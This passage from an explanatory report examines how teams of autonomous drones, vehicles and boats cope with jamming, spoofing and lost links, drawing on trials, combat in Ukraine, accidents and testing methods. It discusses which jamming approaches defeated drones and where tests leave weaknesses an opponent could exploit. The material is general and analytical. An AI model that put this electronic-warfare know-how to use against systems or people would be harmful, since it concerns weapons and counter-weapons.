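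Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That is plausible, but it does not fully rule out a fault in the software, since the rule that made cars wait for an answer was part of the design. Waymo says it introduced these confirmations out of caution when its service was small. They had worked in smaller outages, so the company had little warning from experience of what would happen at a larger scale.

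Cars also blocked other cars. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that staff may need to free some vehicles before others, which is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats each car as independent. The same problem could arise when a dozen drones wait above one landing site.

Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. This replaced many separate decisions with a single one for the whole fleet. Coordination with the city was slower, as officials had trouble reaching the company that night and made contact only after the mayor called personally.

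### Ways to reduce the load

Grouping alerts is the simplest way to reduce the supervisor's workload when many alerts have the same cause. If a jammer cuts off twenty drones, the supervisor can receive one alert that lists them all, and one order can cover the drones that are still reachable. A single 60-second decision that settles every case would replace 400 seconds of separate answers. Grouping can hide an exception, such as a drone with a nearly empty battery, so the display should keep unusual cases separate.

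An experiment by Patel and colleagues suggests that summaries should not replace detail. Fourteen people tried four versions of a display with no information loss. They reported the best awareness and the most trust when the display combined labels beside each robot with panels summarising the whole team. Their scores did not differ significantly between versions, perhaps because they improved with practice regardless of the display.

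Showing the age of data is also easy. The display can draw a circle around the drone's last known position and expand it at the drone's top speed, instead of leaving an old icon in place. At 15 m/s, the circle reaches a radius of 900 m after a minute, which shows the supervisor how uncertain the drone's position is. With twenty drones out of contact, however, the circles would soon cover the map. A planned route can narrow the area, but only if the drone is still following it.

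Adaptive automation takes over more work when the supervisor is busy. The supervisor can decide when this should happen, but may decide too late if overloaded. Software can decide instead, though a wrong or abrupt change may add to the confusion. Hussein and colleagues favour letting both contribute, and they describe triggers based on the state of the system, its surroundings and the person. Under jamming, a sudden loss of several links would probably be a better trigger than a rising heart rate, because the loss comes before the overload.

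Software at the ground station cannot give new instructions to agents that are out of contact, so this remedy requires the additional autonomy to be on board before the links fail. That autonomy can also leave the supervisor less aware of what the team is doing, which makes a later handover harder. Waymo's main fix, which gives its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, has a similar trade-off. It removes many requests for human help, but also some human checks in unusual conditions. If a military team relaxed its checks whenever it detected jamming, an opponent could use jamming to disable them.

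More staff can help if they can start quickly. In the earlier example, where interference raises demand to 200 per cent of one person's time, two supervisors would have no time to spare, while three would each be busy 67 per cent of the time. Missy Cummings, who studies autonomous systems at George Mason University, argued after the San Francisco outage that regulators should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Such a backup is expensive because most of it would be idle on an ordinary day. It also has to be outside the area of the failure, or the same event may disable it.

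Supervisors who share a team also have to coordinate with each other. On the last OFFSET shift, the two commanders divided the site into east and west. One stayed below the overload threshold throughout and felt that the division reduced the workload. The other, whose workload the researchers did not measure, felt that it added to the workload, because the commanders had to talk more and were unsure whose orders had caused events near the boundary. In another test by Patel and colleagues, without information loss, pairs reported the least workload when they could both talk and see each other's actions on the display. Extra supervisors are therefore most useful when each has a clear area of responsibility and they have their own working link to each other.

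## What field trials, combat and accidents show

Outside the laboratory, reports of how autonomous machines coped with interference often come from people with a stake in the result, such as companies that sell drones or jammers. Military officials publish some results and keep others secret. Journalists who attend a trial are more independent but see only part of it. Accident investigators can usually get flight logs and question the crew, but the two accidents covered here had causes other than interference.

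Most of the evidence also concerns single machines, each with its own crew or target. This evidence can show whether a drone's radio or navigation system withstands jamming, but not whether a team of drones would stay coordinated.

| Event | Did the machines work as a team? | Deliberate interference | Who reports the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska trial, June 2025 | No | Yes | Officials, and journalists who attended |
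| Two Drone Dominance trials, 2026 | No | In separate parts of the second | Officials and jammer makers |
| TORVICE trial, Australia, 2023 | Probably, as a network of ground vehicles | Yes | Three governments |
| L3Harris and Shield AI flight, July 2026 | Yes | Radio threats on a test range | The two companies |
| War in Ukraine, since 2022 | Rarely | Yes | Soldiers, researchers, officials and companies |
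| US Navy drone boats, 2025 | Unclear | None reported | The Navy, unnamed insiders and a video |
| Drone light shows, 2023 and 2024 | Only through a shared flight plan | None reported | Accident investigators |

No event in the table combines a true team, deliberate interference and a published success rate.

### Attack drones under jamming in Alaska

In late June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms, spent four days testing long-range attack drones near Fort Wainwright in Alaska while soldiers tried to jam them. Each drone flew alone. Albon (2025) reported from the range in *Jammed and confused* that neither of the two models tested performed well under interference. On the second day, AV's Red Dragon repeatedly failed to find its target while jammed and eventually crashed into a hill. Dragoon's Sender flew past its target,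 hit the ground and caught fire. Stockman, in *Drones are key to winning wars now. The U.S. makes hardly any*, describes a miss of about 80 feet (24 m) and a drone that nose-dived at launch.

Trent Emeneker, who leads several autonomy projects at DIU, cautioned that nobody could yet separate the effects of jamming from those of software bugs. Red Dragon, for example, does not need satellites to navigate, so satellite jamming alone should not have stopped it from finding a target. The cause could have been a lost command link, a fault in the software that recognises targets, or both. Flying the same route several times with the jammer on and off would help to distinguish these causes.

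By the end of the event, both models had struck closer to their targets. The companies had fixed some problems between flights, but the interference had also changed. According to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (2025), the soldiers' equipment, much of it more than 20 years old, had less effect on the first day than DIU wanted. It was more effective by the end of the second day, partly because the soldiers had switched from jamming command links to jamming satellite navigation. The closer impacts may therefore reflect improvements to the drones or a shift in the jamming away from their weakest point.

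Five companies attended, some with radios instead of drones, and for most it was the first test outside a laboratory. The trial is good evidence that these prototypes were not ready, but weaker evidence about drones in general, partly because DIU's two Ukrainian contractors, whose drones were already flying in the war, did not take part.

### The two Drone Dominance trials

The Drone Dominance Program is a $1.1 billion Pentagon effort to buy more than 200,000 cheap one-way attack drones by 2027. The Pentagon uses trials called Gauntlets to decide which companies receive orders.

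The first trial of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and March 2026, with 25 companies and, according to Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*, roughly 800 flights in two weeks. Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* describes the long-range mission, in which four drones had to find stationary targets at 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 km without jamming. A British company, Skycutter, won the trial with 99.3 points. Its drone, developed with the Ukrainian maker SkyFall, receives commands through an optical fibre, so a radio jammer cannot cut its control link, but the long-range mission did not test this advantage. DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program* quotes officials who called the ranking a "snapshot" of performance on these missions, not a list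 of the best drones.

The organisers planned a much harder second trial at Fort Carson, Colorado. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* describes plans for continuous interference with command links and satellite navigation, and for strikes up to 20 km away. Accounts of the event itself describe a less demanding test. ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order* puts the long-range mission at 15 km and reports that drones faced electronic warfare in separate parts of the range set aside for it.

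| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 25 | 19 |
| Flights | About 800 | 1,858 |
| Longest mission | 10 km | 15 km |
| Jamming | None on the long-range mission | In separate lanes |
| Operators' practice beforehand | Two hours | Four days planned |
| Announced long-range result | 24 per cent of drones reached 10 km | All 11 models tested reached 15 km |

The last row comes from a DIU post that Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, quotes as evidence of better drones. The drones probably were better, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. In the first trial, each company seems to have had one attempt at 10 km. If a model in the second trial had several attempts at 15 km and only one had to succeed, the test was easier to pass. A drone with a 24 per cent chance of success on each flight would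 have about a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten flights. The operators also had more practice, and companies had to qualify in June. If the long-range flights took place outside the jamming lanes, as ExecutiveGov's description suggests, the 15 km result doesn't show how well the drones cope with jamming.

Three companies supplied the interference. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua names two of them, the Ukrainian companies Phantom Defense and Unwave. Phantom Defense reports that its equipment suppressed drones in the trial and intercepted their video, but it did not release the number of drones, the models or the success rate, as Channel 24's *Украинские силы РЭБ подавляли сигналы дронов на военной базе США* points out. DIU's announcement of the results gives no figures for the electronic-warfare lanes either.

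The accounts also disagree about the size of the trial. LB.ua reports that 14 drone makers took part between 24 August and 2 September, while Channel 24, citing a US Army command, reports 19 makers between 16 August and 5 September. LB.ua's figures may cover only the jamming tests, in which case five companies did not fly in them.

The Pentagon plans to order about 60,000 drones from the top five companies in each of two categories. The judges also considered operators' opinions and each company's manufacturing capacity, so a high rank is not proof that a drone resists jamming. The announced results do not cover how well drones work together, although under the plans, systems that let one person control several drones would have an advantage.

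### Two trials of cooperating machines

In the TORVICE trial, Australian scientists attacked British and American robotic vehicles to find their weaknesses. AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, the UK and the US, ran the trial at the Cultana training area in South Australia from 4 September to 5 October 2023. Savage (2024), writing for the defence publisher Janes, lists five unarmed vehicles: two six-wheeled British Vikings, and a Jeep and two Ford Raptors that the US Army had fitted with its own autonomy system. The attacks included electronic warfare, lasers, and interference with position and timing.

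U.S. Indo-Pacific Command calls the vehicles a network, and the Australian Department of Defence (2024) says the test was whether they could complete their missions and keep the network connected. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. A vehicle with a stored route can finish its reconnaissance after the network has split, and every vehicle in a connected network can still go to the wrong place if the network's position data are false.

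The governments have not published how often the vehicles managed either. *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*, from Dstl, the British defence laboratory that took part, mentions many missions, such as route reconnaissance, but gives no success rate. The governments have good reason to withhold results, since a list of the attacks that worked would help an opponent. The trial therefore shows that three governments considered the problem serious enough to spend a month on it, but it shows little about how well the vehicles coped. The official descriptions also leave unclear how much the vehicles depended on one another, since five vehicles can share a radio network while each follows its own plan.

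The second trial was a flight test by two American companies. L3Harris (2026), a defence contractor, announced on 16 July 2026 that it and Shield AI, which makes autonomy software, had flown several drones that responded to radio threats without human input. By the companies' account, it worked in three steps:

1. A drone detected an unknown transmitter and worked out what kind of threat it was.
2. It shared this information through L3Harris's software for managing the radio spectrum.
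3. Shield AI's software, running on board one of the aircraft, sent the drones that followed on a new route through a safer area.

This counts as teamwork because the later drones benefited from something only an earlier one had sensed. It also went beyond the companies' simulated test in February, after which L3Harris had promised flights with actual transmitters. The announcement does not give the number of drones, attempts or failures.

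The companies describe a team that avoids interference, which is easier than working inside it. A new route helps only if the following drones receive it, so the method needs a working link when the danger is discovered. If a jammer cuts off the first drone before it reports, the only sign the others get is its silence. A transmitter that stays off until the team arrives would give the first drone nothing to detect. The companies may have tested such cases, but the announcement does not mention them.

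DARPA's OFFSET exercise remains the best detailed public record of a large team in the field. Faults, rather than an opponent, caused its network problems.

### What Ukraine's drones have met in combat

Ukraine provides by far the largest record of drones operating under jamming, but nearly all of it concerns single drones, each with its own crew. The best loss estimates come from researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, who had access to Ukrainian officers and military data. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), by Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, estimates that Ukraine lost about 90 per cent of the drones it used between February and July 2022, and that small quadcopters lasted around three flights on average. If each drone has a one-in-three chance of being lost on each flight, and losses are independent, a team of three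 would return complete from about 30 per cent of its flights and a team of twelve from fewer than 1 per cent.

Watling and Reynolds's *Meatgrinder* (2023) put Ukrainian losses at about 10,000 drones a month and linked them to Russian electronic warfare, which had at least one major system for every 10 km of front. Their *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's camera, failed to reach their targets. The rate varied with the sector and the pilot's skill. Both the loss and failure figures include the effects of gunfire, faults and mistakes as well as jamming, so neither measures losses to jamming alone.

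Both sides have responded by using radio less. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass fibre as it flies, and commands and video travel through the fibre. Russian units brought such drones into wide use in 2024, and Ukrainian units followed. The fibre protects the drone's command link very well, but it adds weight, limits range and can snag or break. It also connects a drone only to its own pilot, so it does much less for coordination within a team. The drones could exchange messages through their ground stations, but they would have to avoid crossing one another's fibres, and the stations would become single points of failure.

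With terminal guidance, software on the drone tracks a target the pilot has chosen and steers the last part of the flight if the link fails. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study for the American think tank CSIS, Bondar (2025) reports that drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent without it. A gain of this size is plausible where jamming is heaviest close to the target. But the comparison is not a controlled experiment, and units may give the more expensive drones to better pilots or easier targets. As with every permissive lost-link rule, another drawback is that nobody can call off the drone once the link is gone.

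More recent Ukrainian tests are consistent with some progress. *В Україні випробували нові FPV-дрони, стійкі до РЕБ* (Головне в Україні) reports that the defence ministry tested FPV drones from eight makers under several kinds of jamming, over distances of up to 25 km, and that some completed their tasks. The ministry did not say how many failed.

Small swarms have also been used in combat. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, typically with three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs. Other units had used up to eight drones together, and the company had tested the software with 25. The supervisors chose the area, and the drones coordinated among themselves which would strike and when. This is the clearest case of true teams in combat, but the number of uses does not show how often the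 drones lost contact with one another, or whether a team did better than three separate drones would have.

### How combat figures mislead and go out of date

Jammer makers report results as impressive as those of drone makers. *Ukrainian brigade trials Serval Cube EW dome in combat-like conditions* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that a jammer called Serval Cube suppressed every drone that a Ukrainian brigade launched at it in a trial. *РЕБ від української компанії єдиним заглушив дрон на навчаннях НАТО у Латвії* (LB.ua, 2026) reports Unwave's claim that its system was the only one to jam a drone at a NATO exercise in Latvia in May 2026, causing the drone to lose control and fall. If that is true, the other jammers at the exercise failed. Both reports can be accurate because the outcome depends on the particular drone and jammer, so a success rate that does not specify both cannot be applied to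 another battlefield.

Large totals also don't show what share of the drones was stopped. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian producer that neutralized more than 7,000 drones over 100 square kilometers*, credits Phantom Defense with neutralizing more than 7,000 in a year, or about 19 a day. That could be nearly all the drones that entered the area or a small fraction of them.

Drones that fail also leave less evidence than drones that return, which creates survivorship bias. Suppose a unit launches 100 reconnaissance drones. Forty fly into heavy jamming, and none return. The other sixty meet little jamming, and fifty return. The engineers then have logs only from flights with little jamming, so jamming looks like a minor problem. The crew of a lost drone saw the picture break up, but they may not be able to tell whether the cause was jamming, a hill between the drone and its pilot, a flat battery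 or a bullet.

Success rates per flight leave out missions that were never flown. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a drone unit of Ukraine's International Legion, wrote in *War on the Rocks* in June 2025 that 43 per cent of the unit's sorties hit their target. The rate was between 20 and 30 per cent when it included missions the unit declined because of bad weather, technical trouble or interference. A sensible unit declines more missions as jamming gets heavier, so the success rate per flight can stay steady while the drones become much less useful.

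Other evidence is secret. DIU did not name the two Ukrainian companies in its project because of the danger to them, and a Russian attack destroyed one company's production facilities. Armies also have reason to hide a jammer's successes and a drone's weaknesses, because an opponent who learned of them would change frequency or exploit the weakness. The results they do release tend to support a purchase or a request for funds.

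Even an accurate figure soon becomes outdated. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told a US congressional subcommittee in March 2024 that Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, hit its target in Ukraine about 70 per cent of the time at first and 6 per cent after six weeks, because Russian forces had adapted their jamming. A shell is simpler than a drone and harder to reprogram in the field, so Excalibur may be an extreme case. But the Drone Dominance trials are about six months apart, more than four times as long as Excalibur's decline took. A drone that passed the jamming lanes in August could meet quite different interference by the time a unit receives it.

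The pace also affects teams that depend on learned or carefully tuned behaviour. Unlike a new radio on one drone, a change in how a team shares messages has to reach every member before the next mission. If only half of the drones have the new software, the update itself may split the team.

### Two accidents with drone boats

In July 2025 the US Navy tested drone boats from rival makers off California. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, reports that one boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix its software, another boat ran into it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) adds that the second boat approached at high speed and appeared to continue on its course after the collision.

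None of these accounts mentions jamming. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the cause was human error and software failure, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' systems and autonomy software from other companies. The source is anonymous, and the Navy and both makers declined to comment, so this explanation is provisional.

The collision is still relevant to lost-link rules that make an agent stop, because a stopped boat is safe only if the others detect it. Under jamming, the stalled boat could not have announced that it had stopped, so the other boats would have had to detect it with their own sensors. In this case, the second boat hit the stalled one even though no opponent was making detection harder.

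The cause of an accident on 23 June is better documented. An unmanned boat accelerated and capsized the support vessel towing it, throwing the captain into the water. The captain declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying that the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". According to a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that removed the safety lock on the boat's autonomous mode. In that mode the boat had to keep 80 m away from all other objects, which is impossible on a short tow rope. This would explain why it sped away and swerved, but not why it later turned back towards the capsized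 vessel.

The captain of the support vessel had no means of taking control. After the accident, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. Both changes would also help if an opponent sent a false command. The button, for example, works whether or not the radio message is genuine.

The boat that stalled in July appeared to be a Corsair, made by Saronic. Small Wars Journal's *American Sea Drones See Combat Debut* (2026) reports that, according to the US military, three Corsairs hit a maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base a year later, on 12 July 2026. The strike shows that these boats can reach a defended port. It is evidence of resistance to jamming only if someone tried to jam them, and calculating a success rate requires knowing how many boats were launched.

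### Light shows that lost their formation

Drone light shows put hundreds of aircraft close together over water or near a crowd. The drones usually follow precomputed paths and do not negotiate with one another, so they are not teams in the full sense, but they share a plan and a ground station and are often the same model. Accident investigators have published findings on two serious failures.

The first was in Melbourne on 14 July 2023, when an operator launched 500 drones over Victoria Harbour. *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025), a summary from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), reports that the pilot soon noticed many drones out of position, by eye and from errors on the ground station's screen. The fleet still moved automatically from the launch area towards the show area. More errors followed, drones collided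 with one another, and some left the area their software was supposed to keep them in. In all, 427 drones were lost, or 85 per cent of the fleet, and 191 were never recovered from the water.

Wind caused 427 drones to fall into the Yarra River during a show, according to Australian Aviation's *Wind caused 427 drones to plummet into Yarra River*. Nobody had checked the wind speed at the show's altitude, and the pilot did not know that the ground station could display the wind affecting the drones. According to DroneXL (2025), the operator now sends up a single drone first to test the wind and has reduced the pilot's workload. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) recommended that the software's maker add visual and audible alerts.

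The Melbourne show is a good example of common-cause failure. Drones that lost position in the wind became obstacles for the rest, which made the failure worse. Interference with satellite navigation over the whole harbour could cause the same chain of events. The automatic move to the show area also contributed to the problem. A rule that held the fleet until nearly every drone was in position could have stopped the show before the drones spread out, whatever had displaced them.

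On 21 December 2024, several drones lost control and fell during a show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, and one seriously injured a child. The company Sky Elements was operating 500 drones, according to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US accident investigator. DroneXL (2025) summarises the investigators' early findings: a file with launch settings had not been properly sent to the aircraft, and the show was misaligned by 7 degrees. These preliminary findings point to mistakes in preparation, not jamming.

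A 7-degree misalignment moves a drone's path by about 12 m if it flies 100 m from the centre of rotation. If every drone had used the same rotated plan, the formation would have kept its shape but flown in the wrong place, as it would if spoofing had shifted every drone's position equally. If only some had received the correct file, drones following different versions of the plan could have crossed paths.

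A launch file, like a recall order, may not reach every drone. If each of 500 drones has a 99.9 per cent chance of receiving the file, all of them will receive it only about 61 per cent of the time. An operator can prevent drones from launching with different versions by requiring every drone to confirm its version before any take off. Drones in a light show can wait on the ground for the last confirmation, but a team already flying under jamming may have to act without it.

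## How these systems are tested, and what the tests leave out

No published trial gives a success rate for a true team under deliberate interference, partly because such a trial is hard to run. It needs many machines, a place where testers may disrupt radio signals, and a realistic opponent. Cheaper tests leave out at least one of these, so developers combine several kinds of test.

### From simulation to service

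| Test | What it can show about a team | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the team copes with thousands of combinations of trouble, including fatal ones | Anything the model omits or gets wrong |
| Real hardware fed simulated signals | How the actual radios, receivers and software respond | Flight, wind and vibration |
| Shielded chamber | How real antennas respond to jamming and spoofing | Realistic distances between agents |
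| Open-air range | Flight, terrain and interference together | Many kinds and strengths of interference |
| Exercise | How supervisors, crews and several systems work together | Repetition, and control over what varies |
| Monitoring in service | Real conditions and real opponents | A record of the interference, and logs from lost machines |

A team can crash thousands of times at little cost only in simulation. But Schmidt and Guertin (2026) warn in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that even small modelling errors can make results look far too good. Both used to direct the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, which oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. They describe how the builders of a combat simulator for the F-35 fighter underestimated the work, abandoned their first design and started again. The second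 version succeeded, but came into use only after the manufacturer had built more than 1,000 aircraft.

Good models of an opponent's equipment are also scarce. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its 2025 report, warns that rival powers develop weapons faster than the Pentagon develops validated models of them. Recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated.

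Testers can feed simulated signals to real radios and autopilots instead of modeling them, but the work grows quickly with team size. Twelve agents have 66 links between them, and the equipment must weaken the signal on each link to match a simulated distance that keeps changing. A spoofing test also needs signal generators that share a clock. If two generators differ by even a microsecond, the agents may detect that timing error instead of the spoofing.

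The walls of a shielded chamber absorb radio waves, so testers can transmit without affecting anyone outside, but the short distances can make spoofing too easy to detect. The extra signal path that Park and Yoo's method detects was only 20 cm long in the earlier outdoor example. In a chamber, with a drone 5 m from the team's centre and a transmitter 10 m away, it would be about 1.2 m. A detector could therefore pass in the chamber and fail outdoors, where the extra path is only a sixth as long.

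Exercises can expose problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as the network restarts that overloaded a commander in DARPA's OFFSET exercise. They are also expensive and hard to organise, and Schmidt and Guertin say programmes often cut them to save time or money. Monitoring in service lasts longest, but operators seldom know exactly what interference their machines met. The same problem can arise on test ranges, and DOT&E wants them to have mobile equipment that records the signals present during a test. Without such a record, testers may not know whether a drone resisted a jammer or the jammer failed.

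### Why open-air tests understate the threat

Jamming affects everyone in range, so American testers need approval before they disrupt GPS or communications. Defense News reported in July 2025 that the Pentagon, the FAA and the Federal Communications Commission all have rules on this. Outside a military base, testers also need a waiver to fly drones beyond the operator's sight. Many ranges lack electronic warfare equipment. Small companies struggle to get time at the best ranges, such as White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, because the most complex weapons programmes also need them.

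The Defense Innovation Unit began looking for a site a year before its June 2025 trial. Its first choice was Ukraine, but approval became unlikely, and other countries had restrictions similar to those in the United States. It settled on Alaska, where few people live close enough for the jamming to affect them.

A fatal crash near White Sands illustrates the danger to others. On 14 May 2026, an air ambulance hit a mountain near Ruidoso, New Mexico, while the military was jamming GPS in the area. All four people on board died. *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that an air traffic controller had persuaded the military to stop jamming when the pilots reported trouble, but the jamming was allowed to resume after the pilots said they could see the airport. Investigators have not yet determined the cause, and a retired airline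 pilot told reporters that losing GPS should not by itself cause a crash.

AOPA's *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain* reports that an official notice had warned pilots to expect interference within 240 nautical miles (444 km) of a point in the range. Lisa Dyer of the GPS Innovation Alliance, which represents companies that depend on GPS, says testers have sometimes given no notice. The alliance has suggested finding a larger test range, according to *Director of GPS Innovation Alliance warns of risks to civilians* (Vincent, 2026).

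Spoofing tests can disrupt GPS over a wide area even when the false signals are contained. Todd Humphreys, who worked on the 2012 spoofing tests, has also taken part in tests at White Sands. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026), he explains that the Army placed powerful jammers around the range to drown out the false signals before they could mislead civilian aircraft. The jamming causes those aircraft to lose GPS instead.

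Testers can reduce the affected area by using a weaker jammer closer to the drones, but the interference then varies more across a team. In open space, a 0.1 W jammer 500 m away delivers as much power to the nearest drone as a 10 W jammer 5 km away. Suppose four drones fly 400 m apart in a line leading away from the jammer. The farthest drone receives about 65 per cent as much interference as the nearest from the distant jammer, but only about 9 per cent as much from the close one. The weak jammer might therefore cut off one drone where the strong one would cut off all four, so the test could miss a common-cause failure.

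The jammers are often outdated as well. The Army unit in Alaska had equipment designed for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, when opponents' radios were less able to change frequency and avoid detection. Defense News quotes a 2021 report by the US National Academies, which found that most tests used old threat systems. In 2025, DOT&E was still asking for more transmitters, and more varied ones, as well as ranges where several uncrewed systems can operate together with their own allotted frequencies. Secrecy also limits open-air tests, because anyone close enough can record the signals.

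A drone that fails a test against a 20-year-old jammer will probably struggle against a modern one. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a drone that can cope with the old jammer may still struggle against a modern one.

Access to ranges has improved since the Alaska trial. According to ExecutiveGov's *Army Range Access Effort Draws More Than 120 Companies*, companies once waited 12 to 18 months for time on an Army range. In August 2026 the Army opened several sites to them, and the average wait is now 33 days. MeriTalk's *Army’s Permissive Test Ranges Aim to Speed Industry Testing and Fielding* describes an event at Camp Grayling in Michigan where 17 transmitters imitated threats and companies could adjust their systems and try again. The Army plans three more events in 2027. Neither account gives results or mentions a test of a coordinated team.

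Five federal departments agreed in November 2026 to coordinate tests of counter-drone equipment with the aviation and communications regulators, according to MeriTalk's *Five Federal Agencies Agree to Coordinate Counter-Drone Technology, Aviation Safety*. Coordination could make the tests safer for other aircraft, but it may not allow stronger jamming.

### How much a set of tests can cover

Suppose that testers want to vary five factors, each with four settings:

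| Factor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links | All working | A quarter of messages lost, in bursts | Team split in two | Supervisor cut off |
| Satellite navigation | Working | Jammed | One agent spoofed | Same slow shift for every agent |
| Sensing | Clear daylight | Darkness | Smoke | One agent sends false reports |
| When trouble starts | At take-off | In mid-task | While agents share out tasks | On the way home |
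| Extra simulated agents to supervise | None | 10 | 20 | 40 |

Five factors with four settings each give $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations, but 16 well-chosen runs can include every pair of settings from different factors. In the grid below, the rows show the state of the links and the columns show the state of satellite navigation. The three digits in each cell are the settings for sensing, start of trouble and extra agents, in that order.

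| | Working | Jammed | One agent spoofed | Every agent shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All links working** | 1-1-1 | 2-3-4 | 3-4-2 | 4-2-3 |
| **Messages lost** | 2-2-2 | 1-4-3 | 4-3-1 | 3-1-4 |
| **Team split** | 3-3-3 | 4-1-2 | 1-2-4 | 2-4-1 |
| **Supervisor cut off** | 4-4-4 | 3-2-1 | 2-1-3 | 1-3-2 |

For example, "4-1-2" in the third row stands for a run in which the team is split, satellite navigation is jammed, one agent sends false reports, trouble starts at take-off, and the supervisor has 10 extra agents.

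If a failure needs three particular settings at once, this plan will probably miss it. The 16 runs include 160 of the 640 possible triples, and including them all would take at least 64 runs. The plan also omits the run with every factor at setting 4, a combination an opponent might aim for. In that run, a team cut off from its supervisor drifts off course on the way home while one member sends false reports.

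Including a combination once also says little about how often the team would fail in it. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a system has a 5 per cent chance of failing each independent run, the probability that it completes 59 runs without a failure is $(1 - 0.05)^{59}$, or 4.8 per cent. Fifty-nine runs without a failure therefore support a failure rate below 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If one run fails, testers need 93 runs in total to support the same claim. To support a failure rate below 1 per cent with the same confidence, they need 299 runs without a failure.

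When a team of drones is tested, each whole mission has to count as one trial. Twelve drones that complete five missions have made 60 successful flights, but those flights are not independent, because one jammer can affect all twelve drones. Five successful missions out of five show only that the failure rate is below 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The result also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If testers spread 59 missions over the 16 combinations, each gets three or four. A team that fails half the time in one combination would still complete all four missions there about 6 per cent of the time. Flying 59 missions in every combination would take 944 in total. The second Drone Dominance trial had about twice that many flights, but most involved one drone rather than a team.

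Rare weaknesses matter more when an opponent can exploit them. Suppose a team always fails in one of the 1,024 combinations and never in the others. A test of 59 missions with randomly chosen combinations would miss this weakness about 94 per cent of the time. If every combination were equally common, the weakness would affect about one mission in a thousand, but an opponent who discovered it could try to recreate that combination in every mission. An opponent could also use a form of interference that is not in the table.

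### What the Pentagon's guidebook offers

The Department of Defense guidebook of September 2025 names 29 methods for testing autonomous systems. Six are especially relevant to teams under interference:

- **Mixed live and virtual tests** combine real machines with simulated ones. Four real drones could fly alongside forty simulated ones, which would give the supervisor a realistic load at much lower cost. The simulated drones' links are only as realistic as the model, however.
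- **Adversarial testing** makes someone responsible for causing the system to fail. This is the closest substitute for an opponent, provided that the attackers can choose the moment and change their methods.
- **Failure-path testing** follows the consequences of a fault. For a team, the path could run from a jammed link to a return order that only some drones receive, and then to a near-collision above the landing site.
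- **Cognitive instrumentation** records the system's internal decisions. In Alaska, such records could have helped to separate the effects of jamming from software bugs. They could also show that a drone succeeded by luck.
- **Assurance cases** set out the argument that a system is safe, with the evidence and assumptions behind each claim. If the case for a team assumes that its members fail independently, reviewers can find that assumption and challenge it.
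- **Post-acceptance testing** continues after the system enters service. It matters because software updates and new jammers can both make earlier results obsolete.

The guidebook's scope includes systems that work with other machines and with people, but none of its 29 methods is specifically for teams of machines. Testers must decide for themselves, for example, what counts as one run and how to compare records from agents whose clocks are out of sync. One method covers the performance of people working with autonomous systems, which would include a supervisor's workload. But according to the guidebook, the department's models and measures in this area are not yet comprehensive or mature.

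Programmes are also free to ignore the guidebook, because it is only advice. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) therefore examined the department's binding policies. For the two types of programme that account for most weapons spending, these policies largely left out early involvement of testers, repeated testing during development and continuing feedback from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which would have required the Navy's test plans to include agreements on user feedback.

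### Cuts to independent oversight

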